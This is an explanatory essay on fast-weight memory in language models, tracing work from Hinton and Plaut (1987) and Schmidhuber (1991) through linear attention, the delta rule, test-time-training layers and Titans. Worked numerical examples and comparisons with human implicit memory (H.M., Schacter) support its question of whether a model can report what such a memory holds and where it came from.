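# Fast Weights and Test-Time Training: Memory a Language Model Uses but May Not Be Able to Report

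## What it means for a model to store, use and report its past

Fast weights are neural network parameters that change while the network processes an input, storing part of that input. The idea dates from the 1980s. Language-model researchers returned to it in the 2020s, largely through test-time training, in which a model adjusts some of its weights by small learning steps on the text it is reading. This is attractive because the weights take up the same space however much text the model has read. An ordinary language model keeps a separate record of each piece of text it may need again, so its memory grows with the text.

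In exchange, the model gives up a record that it can consult item by item. A memory made of weights may well improve a model's predictions, but the model may or may not be able to state, when asked, what the memory contains and where the contents came from. Asking this question precisely requires some machine-learning vocabulary and a distinction that psychologists drew for human patients.

### Weights, activations and the gradient step

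A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Layer after layer, the network multiplies these vectors by tables of numbers and passes the results through a simple fixed function. In symbols, one layer computes

h = f(Wx)

where x is the vector coming in, h the vector going out and f the fixed function. The table W consists of weights. The numbers in x and h are activations: the network computes them afresh for each input and, unless something saves them, discards them afterwards. One run of an input through all the layers is a forward pass, and in a language model it ends in a probability for every token that might come next.

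Training sets the weights. A loss function L measures how far the output fell short of the right answer, and calculus gives the gradient, which tells how much L would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets how far the weights move in each update. Developers repeat this update over an enormous body of text, then stop and release the model. After that, the model processes every user's text with the same weights, called the slow weights. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes a common division in which a model's parameters are its long-term memory and its activations are its short-term memory. Fast weights don't fit neatly into either category, because they are parameters but may last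 no longer than a single document.

### Attention and its cache

The layer above handles one token at a time. Attention is the operation that carries information between tokens. From each token's vector the network computes three more, again by multiplying with slow weights: a key, which serves as an address; a value, which is the content filed under that address; and a query, which the network uses to search the addresses. For a query q, the operation returns

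Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with a = softmax(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, d is the length of the key vectors, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive shares that add up to one. Suppose a text mentions that Maria's train leaves at 6:40 and, some pages later, reaches the words "Maria's train leaves at". The query at that point matches the keys around "6:40" better than the others, so their values get most of the total share and the network can copy the time.

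To avoid recomputing all this for each new token, the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the attention cache, also called the KV cache. The context window is the stretch of text that attention can reach. Cached entries are vectors, and in the upper layers each already contains information from the tokens before it. But every token has a separate entry at its own position, and later tokens do not overwrite it. That is why a model can often quote a passage in its window exactly and report whether it came before or after another.

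### Why a weight cannot be looked at

Nothing of the kind exists for something stored in a weight, as a network small enough to work by hand shows. The network has two weights, both initially zero, and its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first training example pairs the input (1, 2) with the target 10. With the loss ½(y − 10)² and a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient step adds 0.1 × (10 − y) × (1, 2) to the weights. They become (1, 2), and the network now outputs 5 for that input. The second example pairs the input (2, −1) with the target 5. The network outputs 0, so the step adds 0.1 × 5 × (2, −1), and the weights become (2, 1.5). The network now outputs 5 for the first input and 2.5 for the second, each halfway to its target.

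Both lessons changed the weights, but neither is stored as a separate item. The same two lessons in reverse order leave exactly the same weights, and so does a single different lesson, that the input (2, 1.5) should give 10. Someone who had only the two weights could not tell how many lessons there had been or which came first. The network has even less to go on, because the forward pass never gives it the weights as an input and only multiplies them by whatever comes in. A stored item can therefore be seen only through its effect on a particular query, and the wrong query retrieves nothing. On the input (3, −4), this network answers 0, just as it did before any training. Real memories have millions of weights and may keep traces of order that the toy loses, but the network still reads them only through queries.

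Slow weights share this property, so it applies to everything an ordinary model learned in training. A large part of each layer in a standard language model is a feed-forward block, which Jia and colleagues write as FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where x is the block's input. Unlike the per-token keys and values of attention, K and V here are tables of weights that stay the same for every text. Some experiments in the survey found that individual keys respond to patterns a person can recognise in text, and that the matching values favour particular output words. Researchers learned this from outside the model, by running text through it and recording which keys responded. Inside the network, the block can only be queried with an input x, and no x makes it list its rows. The survey also records a disagreement over whether facts are stored mainly in these blocks, in the attention layers or in circuits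 running through both, so a fact may not be stored in a single place.

A memory's read path is the route by which its content gets back into the activations. A stored item can affect what a model does or says only through this path.

### Behaviour, content and source

A person can use a memory without being able to report it. A woman who has typed the keypad code of her office building every morning for years may be unable to tell a visitor the digits over the phone unless she has the keypad under her fingers. Her colleague can recite the code immediately but doesn't remember who told him or when. He can give a correct content report, a statement of what he has stored, but not a source report, a statement of where or when he acquired it. The caretaker who set the code can type it, recite it and say that it dates from the week after a burglary.

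Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, take an example of the colleague's condition from the philosopher Alvin Goldman: many people know that Lincoln was president during the American Civil War without remembering where they learned it. Most adult knowledge is probably like this. The steps also do not strictly build on one another, since a person can remember being told a code on Monday but have forgotten the code.

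Suppose a user mentions early in a very long conversation with a model that she cannot eat peanuts. The sentence later drops out of the context window, but a trace of it remains in the model's fast weights. If the model then proposes a satay without peanuts, and would have included them had the sentence not been stored, the memory has changed its behaviour. If she asks about her diet and the model answers "You can't eat peanuts", that is a content report. If it says "You told me near the start of this conversation", that is a source report. The model can get the content right and the source wrong, for instance by attributing the fact to a document that she never supplied.

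A content report is worth testing for separately only if it is a description that someone could check against the stored material without first watching the behaviour. Stanley and Krakauer describe a boxer who is good at fighting left-handers and cannot describe how he does it, but who can swing his fists and say "this is how you fight a southpaw". They use him to argue, persuasively, that knowledge of facts need not come in words. But a demonstration like his is not enough for testing a memory. A model that has absorbed an author's style can always produce a paragraph in it, and that only repeats the behaviour.

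### Self-report and its imitations

A self-report is a model's statement in words about what its memory holds, where those contents came from, or how the model tends to act. It can be correct for reasons unrelated to the memory. In the peanut case, the model's earlier nut-free recipes may still be in the context window, and the model can infer the allergy from them much as a stranger reading the conversation would. The model may also draw on general knowledge about AI systems. If its training text described test-time training, it can say that its fast weights hold a compressed trace of the conversation, even if its memory is empty.

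A model's report is evidence of access to its memory only if the report depends on the model's internal state. An experimenter can test this by changing the state while keeping the visible text fixed. For example, two copies of a model can have the same text in the window, but one has peanuts in its fast weights and the other has shellfish. If both give the same answer about the user's diet, the answer did not come from the memory, even if it is right for one of them. If the answers differ, each must match what that copy stored, because random damage to the weights would also change the answers. Since 2024, researchers have reported that some models can describe behaviour that fine-tuning (additional training) put into their slow weights. This is suggestive but not direct evidence about fast weights.

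### Memory without recollection in people

Psychologists encountered the gap between using a memory and reporting it long before language models existed. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of both medial temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, known as H.M. The surgery controlled his seizures, but he could no longer form lasting memories of daily events. The psychologist Brenda Milner began to study him in 1955. Milner (1998) recalls in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* that he could remember the number 584 for a quarter of an hour by rehearsing it constantly, but forgot it as soon as his attention turned elsewhere. He could not learn a maze with 28 choice points, because by the end he had forgotten the beginning.

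Then she had him trace a path around a five-pointed star while he could see the star and his hand only in a mirror. He improved along a typical learning curve in 30 trials over three days. After the last trial, he had no idea that he had ever done the task before.

Older cases divide along the same lines as the keypad example. *Implicit Memory* (Schacter, 1987) describes an amnesic patient of the psychologist Édouard Claparède who refused to shake his hand after he had pricked her with a pin, though she did not remember the pinprick. A patient of the neurologist Sergei Korsakoff had forgotten the electric shocks he had received, but when he saw the case that held the apparatus, he said Korsakoff had probably come to electrify him. This is a kind of content report, phrased as a guess and without the source.

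Schacter defined the terms that psychologists still use, implicit and explicit memory. Memory is implicit when earlier experiences "facilitate performance on a task that does not require conscious or intentional recollection" of them, and explicit when the task does require it. He added that these terms describe a person's experience at the moment of retrieval and do not imply two separate stores. He reviews an experiment by Graf and Mandler that illustrates the point, because the same cues tested either kind of memory depending only on the instruction. Subjects studied a list of words and later saw three-letter word beginnings. When they were told to use the beginnings to remember the list, those who had thought about the words' meaning did better. When they were told to write down the first word that came to mind, how they had studied made no difference.

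Implicit memory also differs from explicit memory in more than strength, contrary to what several early writers supposed. Schacter cites a 1970 study by Winnick and Daniel in which reading a word helped people identify it later when it flashed up briefly. Producing the word from a picture or a definition gave no such help but led to much better free recall. A single trace of varying strength could not easily produce both results. The lesson for models is that a good score on behaviour does not predict a good score on report, or the reverse, so experimenters need to measure both.

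The H.M. case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Stanley and Krakauer point out that he received verbal instructions each time he did the mirror task, and that in a later study other amnesic patients improved with unfamiliar tools only when someone explained the tools again each day. He retained precision of movement but relied on the instructions to know what to do. An experiment on a model can have the same flaw if the prompt supplies the information that the memory is supposed to hold.

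Some writers press the likeness between models and people much further. Park (2026), in *Position*, an argument that general intelligence needs an artificial counterpart to explicit memory, holds that language models learn as human implicit memory does: gradually, by correcting errors, with activity spread across the whole network and with automatic retrieval. As an account of slow weights this has something to it. It fits fast weights badly, because they have to take up a passage in one reading. And by Park's own classification, knowledge of general facts belongs to explicit memory in people, yet language models state such facts from their weights all the time. He would answer that they do it as one works an abacus, by following learned rules without understanding the numbers. Perhaps so, but a content report can be correct or incorrect whether or not understanding lies behind it. (Jia and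 colleagues add a verbal trap, since in their survey "implicit memory" means whatever a model's parameters hold, including facts that it can recite perfectly well.)

The comparison with people is limited in two ways. First, Schacter's definition depends on conscious recollection, which no test of a model's output measures. Such a test can show at most whether a report is correct and whether it depends on the memory. Second, H.M. had lost tissue that recollection needed, and practice could not restore it. A model with fast weights has no such injury, and its read path comes from training, so it may fail to report what the memory holds only because nobody trained it to.

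## 1987 to 2021: fast weights and their link to attention

### Two weights on every connection

When a neural network learns something new, it changes weights that earlier lessons also depend on, and it starts to get those lessons wrong unless it rehearses them. *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) proposes a way to recover them with little retraining, by giving every connection two weights. The slow weight changes little at each training step and holds long-term knowledge. The fast weight changes more and decays towards zero, so its size depends only on recent training. The network computes with the sum of the two.

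The idea of a changeable connection predates Hinton and Plaut. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, a primer for neuroscientists, Irie and Gershman (2025) find it in a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and note that Christoph von der Malsburg proposed multiplying slow weights by fast ones in 1981. Hinton and Plaut suggest that fast weights could store a new association after a single presentation, or hold the state of an interrupted procedure while the same units carry out a subroutine. Their own experiment used fast weights to repair old associations that later learning had disrupted.

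They built a network with 10 input units, 100 units in the middle and 10 output units, and trained it to answer each of 100 random strings of ten binary digits with another random string. After 1,300 passes through the list, it knew all 100 pairs. By then the slow weights held the knowledge, because the errors had become tiny and every fast weight shrank by 1% after each update. They then trained the network on five new pairs for 400 passes without rehearsing the old ones, which interfered with its memory of the old pairs. Finally, they retrained it on only some of the original 100. Early in this retraining, the pairs they left out improved nearly as much as the pairs they rehearsed, even when they rehearsed only ten.

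The left-out pairs had nothing in common with the rehearsed ones, but they improved because the network spreads each pair over many weights. Learning the five new pairs had shifted those weights, and correcting the errors on a few old pairs pushed them back towards their old positions, which helped the other old pairs too. Hinton and Plaut compare this to photographs from an out-of-focus camera. Someone who has a blurred and a sharp photograph of the same scene can work out a correction and apply it to every other blurred photograph. For a simpler network with a single layer, Hinton and Plaut calculated that retraining 50 of 100 pairs should at first improve the other 50 by about 94% as much. The benefit fades as retraining continues. It also occurs with slow weights alone, but a correction made in fast weights decays, which restores the network's performance on the five new pairs.

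This result shows that a failed retrieval does not prove the content is gone. A test just before the rehearsal would have found errors on 90 pairs, yet the network could recover them without seeing any of them again. The fast weights held only a correction to be added to the slow weights, so a person who examined the fast weights alone could not have named any of the associations.

### One network that programs another

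Hinton and Plaut's fast and slow weights followed the same learning procedure, and a teacher supplied the right answers throughout, so the network did not control what it stored. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) described a system that learns what to store. It has a slow network and a fast network, and both receive input from the outside world at each moment. The fast network turns its input into the system's output. The slow network outputs changes to the fast network's weights, and these changes take effect at the next moment. Researchers now call such a system a fast-weight programmer.

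The simplest design gives the slow network one output unit for every weight it has to change, which becomes impractical as the fast network grows. Schmidhuber's alternative has one output unit for each input unit of the fast network and one for each of its output units. Each connection changes by the product of the slow network's outputs for the two units it joins. For a fast network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the first design needs a million output units and the second needs 2,000.

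The slow network learns by gradient steps. When the fast network makes an error, the training procedure traces it back to the fast weights that caused it, then to the earlier moments when those weights changed, and finally to the slow weights that produced the changes. The slow network can thus learn to store information that the fast network will need later, without being told what to store. The usual alternative at the time, the recurrent network, feeds its own activations back in at the next moment, so it has to store information about the past in its units. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories*, a journal article on the same design, argued that a single weight may be enough to hold a piece of information over time. Since most networks have many more weights than units, this suggested a large storage capacity.

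In one of the 1991 experiments, which a student, Klaus Bergner, ran, the system had to remember where a driver had parked his car. The simulated driver drove for a random time, parked in one of three slots, saw the slot's name for one step, and left the car there for another random time. Three other inputs turned on and off at random as distractions. At random moments an input unit named WHERE-IS-MY-CAR? came on, and if the car was parked, training supplied the correct slot as the desired output. The system learned the task within 6,000 steps. Its slow network had learned to strengthen the fast connection between the question and the correct slot.

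This is about as simple as a content report can be. The network correctly reports where the driver parked because training rewarded that answer. It could not have reported when the driver parked, because nobody trained it to and its three fast weights, one for each slot, recorded only the place.

### What an additive memory holds

In the notation of attention, the product of two outputs becomes a pair of vectors, a key k and a value v. The additive write to the fast weight matrix W is

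W ← W + v kᵀ

Here v kᵀ is the outer product, a table whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. To look something up, the network multiplies the matrix by a query:

output = W q

After several writes, the output is the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the dot product kᵢ·q (the sum of the products of matching entries). If the keys have length one and are at right angles to one another, a query equal to one of the keys returns only that key's value.

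Keys that a network makes from real text rarely stand at right angles. Take two pairs:

k₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = (1, 0)
k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), v₂ = (0, 1)

Both keys have length one, but their dot product is 0.6. The first write produces a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The second adds a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so the memory ends up with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Querying with k₁ now returns (1, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), and querying with k₂ returns (0.6, 1) instead of (0, 1). Each result includes six tenths of the other stored value, and this leakage is called interference.

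A different text could have produced the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the values (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). The first write gives rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0), the second adds rows (0, 0) and (0, 0.8), and the total is the same matrix as before. In this second history, (1, 0.6) is the correct answer to the query (1, 0), whereas in the first history it is a corrupted one. Since the output depends only on W and q, the two histories give the same output for every query.

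The example generalizes. If the columns of a matrix V are the stored values and the columns of K are their keys, the memory is W = V Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, the values V M with the keys K(M⁻¹)ᵀ give the same W, so infinitely many sets of keys and values produce the same memory. As in the earlier two-weight network, the weights do not record how many writes there were or their order. A model that had only this matrix could not list what had been written to it, however well it was trained.

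Anyone who knew that the keys were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) could solve for both values exactly. The query (1, −0.75) returns v₁ without any leakage because it is perpendicular to k₂, but the network could choose that query only if it already had k₂. In a real model, the slow weights turn tokens into keys and values, and some sequences are far more common in ordinary text than others, so many of the mathematically possible pasts are implausible. A report from such a memory therefore depends partly on what the slow weights make likely, and a model can fill in a plausible past that did not happen.

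### From fast weights to attention

Fast weights attracted little practical work for two decades. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, took them up again for recurrent networks. They argued that such networks had too few kinds of variable, activations that follow the current input and weights that capture lasting regularities, and that synapses in the brain change at many speeds. Their network therefore has a fast matrix A that it updates at each step from its own vector of activations, h:

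A ← λA + η h hᵀ

Each state serves as its own key and value. The number λ, slightly below one, makes old states fade, and η sets the strength of each write. According to a summary by the researcher Hugo Larochelle, the network runs several inner steps of this kind before it takes the next input. Multiplying A by the current state gives a sum of earlier states, each weighted by its recency and its similarity to the current one. The network can therefore attend to its recent past without keeping a copy of each state. But it can return only states that resemble the current one, whereas separate keys and values can link a question to an answer that doesn't resemble it.

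Meanwhile attention itself had become the standard way to process text, and its cache, which grows with every token, had become expensive. In 2020 Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed a cheaper version, linear attention, whose memory has a fixed size. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that its core is the fast-weight programmer of 1991. The argument needs only a few lines. Without the softmax, the output of attention is

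y = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢᵀ q)

The query is the same in every term, so it comes out of the sum:

y = (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q = W q

The bracket is exactly the matrix that additive writing builds. Linear attention keeps the idea of shares that add up to one, but it computes each score by passing the key and the query separately through a function φ whose outputs are positive. The score is then φ(k)ᵀφ(q), and each value's share is its own score divided by the total. The query comes out of the sum again, this time above and below the line:

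y = W φ(q) / (z · φ(q))

For each token, the model adds v φ(k)ᵀ to the matrix W and φ(k) to the vector z, which together replace the whole cache.

The 1991 network matches exactly except for two details. It squashed its fast weights to between 0 and 1, a step the equivalence leaves out. It also did not divide by z, and Irie and Gershman point out that later work found this division unnecessary. They credit Katharopoulos's group with the step from the sum to the running matrix, and find the same algebra in Ba and colleagues and in work on pattern recognition from 1964. The 2021 paper's new contribution was to equate the two families of models and draw conclusions from that. Two of its authors, Schlag and Schmidhuber, had earlier fast-weight work of their own to connect to transformers, but readers can quickly check the algebra themselves.

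Softmax attention does not fit this form because its scores are exponentials, exp(k·q). Moving the query out of the sum would require a function φ with exp(k·q) = φ(k)ᵀφ(q), and no φ with a finite number of outputs satisfies this for all keys and queries. Random features can approximate the exponential, but the approximation becomes exact only with infinitely many of them. To compute attention exactly, a softmax model therefore has to keep every key and value separately.

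With the query (1, 0), softmax gives the two stored pairs shares of 0.60 and 0.40 and returns (0.60, 0.40), which is no better than the matrix's output. (This example omits the scaling by √d, which changes nothing essential.) With the query (10, 0), the shares become 0.98 and 0.02 and the output is (0.98, 0.02), close to the first value. The matrix returns (10, 6) for this longer query, the same mixture as before on a larger scale. Softmax also distinguishes the two histories that produced the same matrix, because with the second history it returns about (1, 0.6) for the longer query. Training can teach a network to single out one stored item by lengthening its queries.

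What a model can report about its past depends as much on how it reads its memory as on what it stores. A linear-attention model produces identical outputs whether it keeps a full list of its keys and values or only the fast-weight matrix. An engineer could read the list, but the network has no better access to its past with the list than with the matrix. Irie and Gershman observe that without a retrieval function that discriminates sharply between items, even an endlessly growing store is only as powerful as one of fixed size.

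### Correcting instead of adding

An additive memory never checks what it already contains. Schlag and colleagues proposed that the model look up the current value for a key before writing, and store only the difference. This is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960 as a way to train networks:

W ← W + (v − W k) kᵀ

In their version the slow weights also compute, for each token, a number β between 0 and 1 that multiplies the correction and so sets how far the new value replaces the old. In the worked example with β = 1, the matrix after the first write has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and querying it with k₂ returns (0.6, 0). Subtracting this from v₂ gives (−0.6, 1). Adding the outer product of that difference and k₂ to the matrix gives rows (0.64, −0.48) and (0.6, 0.8). Querying with k₂ now returns (0, 1), which is v₂, and querying with k₁ returns (0.64, 0.6).

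| Writing rule | Rows of the matrix | Answer to k₁ | Answer to k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Additive, either order | (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
| Delta rule, pair 1 then pair 2 | (0.64, −0.48), (0.6, 0.8) | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Delta rule, pair 2 then pair 1 | (1, 0), (0, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.64) |

The additive rule spreads the error evenly over the two pairs, while the delta rule puts all of it on the older one. The delta-rule matrix therefore depends on the order of the writes, unlike the additive matrix, but the network could not read from it when each pair was written. Different histories can also still produce the same matrix. Writing (0.64, 0.6) under the key (1, 0) and then (−0.48, 0.8) under (0, 1) gives the same delta-rule matrix as the original two pairs.

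Schlag and colleagues prove that the delta rule leaves an old association intact when its key is at right angles to the new key. They contrast this with a rule that Hao Peng and colleagues proposed at about the same time, which shrinks the entire matrix before each write, so that unrelated memories fade too. The guarantee does not apply to k₁ in the example, because k₁ overlaps with k₂. The matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) returns the correct value for both keys. The delta rule would approach this matrix if the two pairs kept alternating, but a model that reads a text once does not get that repetition.

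The delta rule is also a gradient step on half the squared distance between v and W k, with learning rate β. The two-weight network in the earlier worked example learned by the same step, but here the network takes the step while it reads, towards a target set by its own slow weights. Irie and Gershman show that the additive rule is also a gradient step, on the loss −vᵀW k. That loss has no minimum, so writing the same pair twice doubles the stored value, whereas under the delta rule the second write changes nothing. From 2024 on, researchers built test-time-training layers around taking gradient steps during reading, and in 2026 they extended the equivalence with attention to some of these layers.

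### How much fits

A matrix with d columns can hold at most d keys at right angles to one another. With more than d keys, some must overlap and their values must interfere. Schlag and colleagues tested this limit with a pure retrieval task. The model reads a list of random key-value pairs, each key once, and then receives one of the keys as a query. Because the query comes only at the end, the model cannot store just the pair it will need. They trained models on lists of 20 pairs, then 40, and so on up to 600.

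With 64-dimensional keys, ordinary linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. The group also designed a φ that spreads each key over more dimensions, and tested versions with 128, 256 and 384. Each version began to fail as the list approached its limit. Random-feature attention made some errors at every list length. Softmax attention did best, although it struggled to converge fully with more than 500 pairs.

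A second task tested updating. The list had 40 entries but only 20 possible keys, so many keys received new values, and the correct answer was the latest one. The additive rule failed even though the list was well within the memory's capacity. The model learned the task better with the delta rule than with any other rule in the comparison. In both tasks the experimenters supplied the key, and the model never had to list what it had read, so even a perfect score would show only that it could retrieve a value when given a good cue.

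The limits mattered less in ordinary text. The team measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, on long Wikipedia articles. Lower is better. Among their medium-sized models, a standard transformer reached 29.6, linear attention with additive writing 33.0 and the delta rule 31.5. When they let the memory run on through the text instead of clearing it between segments, additive writing broke down, with a perplexity above 260, while the delta rule reached 29.4 with a memory of 0.13 million numbers. Transformer-XL, a transformer that carries part of its cache forward, scored 65.5 with a memory of that size, 30.1 with about eight times as much, and 25.5, well ahead of the delta rule, with 48 times as much.

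Enlarging φ to make room for more associations did not improve the additive models' predictions. Schlag and colleagues suggest that predicting text may not require exact retrieval. If so, a model can predict well from a memory that has lost the details, and good perplexity is weak evidence of what the model could report.

Irie and Gershman describe many recent efficient models, including RetNet, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, as fast-weight programmers that differ mainly in how they let old content decay. These models compete with transformers on average across many language tasks, and some can do things that transformers struggle with, such as tracking whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. But transformers were still much better at precise retrieval in 2025, so Irie and Gershman recommend hybrids for now, in which softmax attention supplies the exact recall that fast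 weights lack.

### Fast synapses in the brain

Neuroscientists have often modelled the brain's short-term memory with recurrent networks whose weights stay fixed after training, so only ongoing activity can hold something like a telephone number. Irie and Gershman propose that rapid changes in synapses, the connections between neurons, could hold some short-term memories instead. They call the proposal speculative but tie it to specific molecules. The matrix W would correspond to the density or conductance of AMPA receptors, the proteins that do most to make a neuron fire when a signal arrives. The value v would correspond to the calcium level in the receiving neuron, which depends mainly on another protein, the NMDA receptor. The key would correspond to the firing of the sending neurons.

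The best evidence for this concerns speed. Experimenters can strengthen the AMPA response within seconds by stimulating both sides of a synapse together, which is fast enough, in principle, to support working memory. Changes in NMDA receptors usually take longer, as changes in the slow weights should. The delta rule may also have a counterpart. Neuroscientists have long modelled a calcium threshold below which a synapse weakens instead of strengthening, and recent activity could set that threshold. The gradual loss of synaptic changes would correspond to decay in the matrix. These findings make a fast-weight memory biologically possible, but they do not show that the brain stores anything as keys and values. The mapping also assumes that keys and queries are the same, which most of the artificial models do not.

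Their most interesting example for the question of report is the hippocampus, a structure inside the medial temporal lobe where synapses can change whether or not the receiving neuron fires. Irie and Gershman describe this as a fast-weight write in which one region supplies the key and the query, a second supplies the value, and a third gives the output. H.M., who had lost much of both medial temporal lobes, could learn to trace a star in a mirror but could not remember having done it. If their description is right, a memory made of fast-changing connections helps people form the kind of recollections that H.M. could no longer form and that healthy people can put into words.

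## 2024 to 2026: layers that train a small memory while reading

The delta rule of 2021 already let a network learn while it read, but it trained only a single matrix. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed that the memory could be any neural network, trained on a text as the model reads it. Ordinary training compresses an enormous body of text into a fixed number of weights, and the resulting models often relate distant pieces of that text well. Sun, Li and colleagues hoped the same procedure would compress a single long document.

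### Training on the text being read

A TTT layer takes the place of attention in a language model. For each token it receives a vector x_t and multiplies it by three tables of slow weights to get a key, a value and a query:

k_t = θ_K x_t, v_t = θ_V x_t, q_t = θ_Q x_t

The memory is a small network f, and its weights W are the fast weights. The inner loop trains f to output the token's value when given its key, an objective that researchers now call key-value binding. Its loss is the squared distance between the network's answer and the value:

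ℓ(W; x_t) = ‖f(k_t; W) − v_t‖²

The layer takes one gradient step on this loss,

W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

and then puts the query through the updated network to produce its output:

z_t = f(q_t; W_t)

The text needs no labels, because each token supplies both the input and the target for training the memory. For the same reason, a single write cannot by itself link a word to an earlier one. For the memory to connect Maria's train with 6:40, other parts of the network must already have added information about the earlier words to the vector at "6:40".

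Ordinary training, the outer loop, sets everything else: the three tables, the starting weights W₀, the rule that picks η for each token, and the rest of the language model. It optimizes only next-token prediction. Improving θ_K, for example, requires computing how a slightly different key would have changed the gradient steps, and through them the later predictions, so the outer loop takes gradients of gradients. Once training ends, only W changes, and it returns to W₀ at the start of each new text. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the same reset in a later design called LaCT, and says that reading the memory does not change it.

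The outer loop therefore determines what the memory stores. Sun and colleagues included θ_V because some of the information in a token may not be worth storing. But training rewards a model for storing a fact in a form it could later state only if stating it also helps to predict the text. The storage is also approximate. In a 125-million-parameter model, the gradient steps lowered the inner loss as the layers read sequences of 2,048 tokens, but never brought it to zero.

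The layer's performance depended most on how often it updated its weights. Suppose that f is a matrix, W₀ is zero and the layer computes every token's gradient at W₀. The memory then outputs zero for every key, so the error is the whole value and each step adds v kᵀ (with η = ½). This is linear attention, and in a test with 125 million parameters, this version of the layer and linear attention both reached a perplexity of 15.23. At the other extreme, the layer computes each token's gradient after all earlier writes, as in the delta rule, which is slow because it must process tokens one at a time. Sun and colleagues used groups of 16 tokens and computed each group's gradients at the weights left by the previous group. This change lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any single component, and the finished layer reached 11.09.

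They also fitted softmax attention into the same scheme, as a learner that has no weights, keeps every training example and compares each new query with all of them. In this view, the attention cache holds those examples uncompressed.

The layer has two versions. In TTT-Linear, the memory f multiplies its input by a square matrix. In TTT-MLP, f has two layers with a nonlinear function between them, and the middle is four times as wide as the input. Both versions rescale the result and add the input back in, which keeps the inner training stable. Among models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, TTT-MLP predicted short texts better than TTT-Linear at every size, but it needed more computation and did worse when computation was equal. On long texts of up to 32,000 tokens, it did better even with equal computation. Mamba, a recurrent model with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after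 about 16,000 tokens, while both TTT versions and the transformer kept predicting better as they read further.

The contents of the larger memory may be harder to report. With a plain matrix, someone who knows the keys can solve for the stored values, as in the two-pair example. In TTT-MLP, each write also changes the first layer, which changes the response to every earlier key, so no such simple calculation exists.

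### Titans: surprise, momentum and forgetting

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, three researchers at Google, trained their memory on the same key-value loss but changed the update. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans + MIRAS*, a later post on Google's research site, describe the aim as a model that updates its core memory while it runs. The module, a neural long-term memory, is a network of one or more layers with this rule:

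M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t is all the memory's weights after token t, and S_t is the change that the token triggers. θ_t sets the size of the new gradient step, as η did in the TTT layer. In Titans, η_t instead sets the momentum, the share of the previous change that carries over. α_t, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old memory that the model discards. The network computes θ_t, η_t and α_t from the current token, so it can, for example, drop the momentum when the subject changes.

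Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", after the observation that people remember events that violate their expectations. They define it as the gradient with respect to the input, but the update cannot use that quantity. A gradient with respect to the input has one number for each entry of the token's vector, while the update needs one number for each weight in M. The update uses the gradient with respect to the memory's weights. For a memory that is a single matrix, this is

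∇ℓ = 2 (M k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

Surprise is thus the memory's error in producing the value, multiplied by the key, which is different from how unusual the text is. A common word can change the memory much more than a rare one if the memory already maps the rare word's key to its value but not the common word's.

The gradient can become tiny after a few surprising tokens, so without momentum the memory would miss what follows, whereas people often remember the whole episode around a surprising moment. For example, suppose a memory has a single weight M, which starts at 0, and θ = 0.25. The first token has key 1 and value 1, so the gradient is 2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −2 and M rises to 0.5. The second token has a gradient of zero, but with η = 0.6 the weight still rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, to 0.8. The third token also has a gradient of zero, but the network sets η = 0 and α = 0.5, so M falls to 0.4.

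Momentum carried part of the first token's trace into the memory while the model was reading the second. Because of forgetting, a weight of 0.4 could be what remains of a strong old write or all of a weak new one. Both effects should make it harder for the model to report the source of a stored association than its content. Unlike the delta rule, forgetting also weakens unrelated associations.

Forgetting improved prediction enough to outweigh this drawback. When Behrouz and colleagues removed it, perplexity rose from 27.01 to 29.04, a larger increase than from removing any other component, and accuracy on a long-context test fell from 92.7% to 85.6%. Replacing the deep memory with a single matrix lowered that accuracy about as much, to 85.3%.

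### Three places for the memory's output

The model reads the memory by passing a query through M without changing M's weights. How the model can use the output depends on where it enters the rest of the network, and the three Titans designs differ on this. Titans includes no experiments in which the models were asked to describe their memories, so the remarks on reporting here are inferences from the architecture.

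Memory as a context (MAC) cuts the text into segments. The vectors of the current segment serve as queries to the memory as it stood after the previous segment. The retrieved vectors, h, then go in front of the segment as if they were extra tokens:

[p₁ … p_N, h, current segment]

The vectors p are slow weights, the same for every text. Attention runs over the whole row, and its output updates the memory. That output also passes through the updated memory to produce a factor that multiplies the layer's final result.

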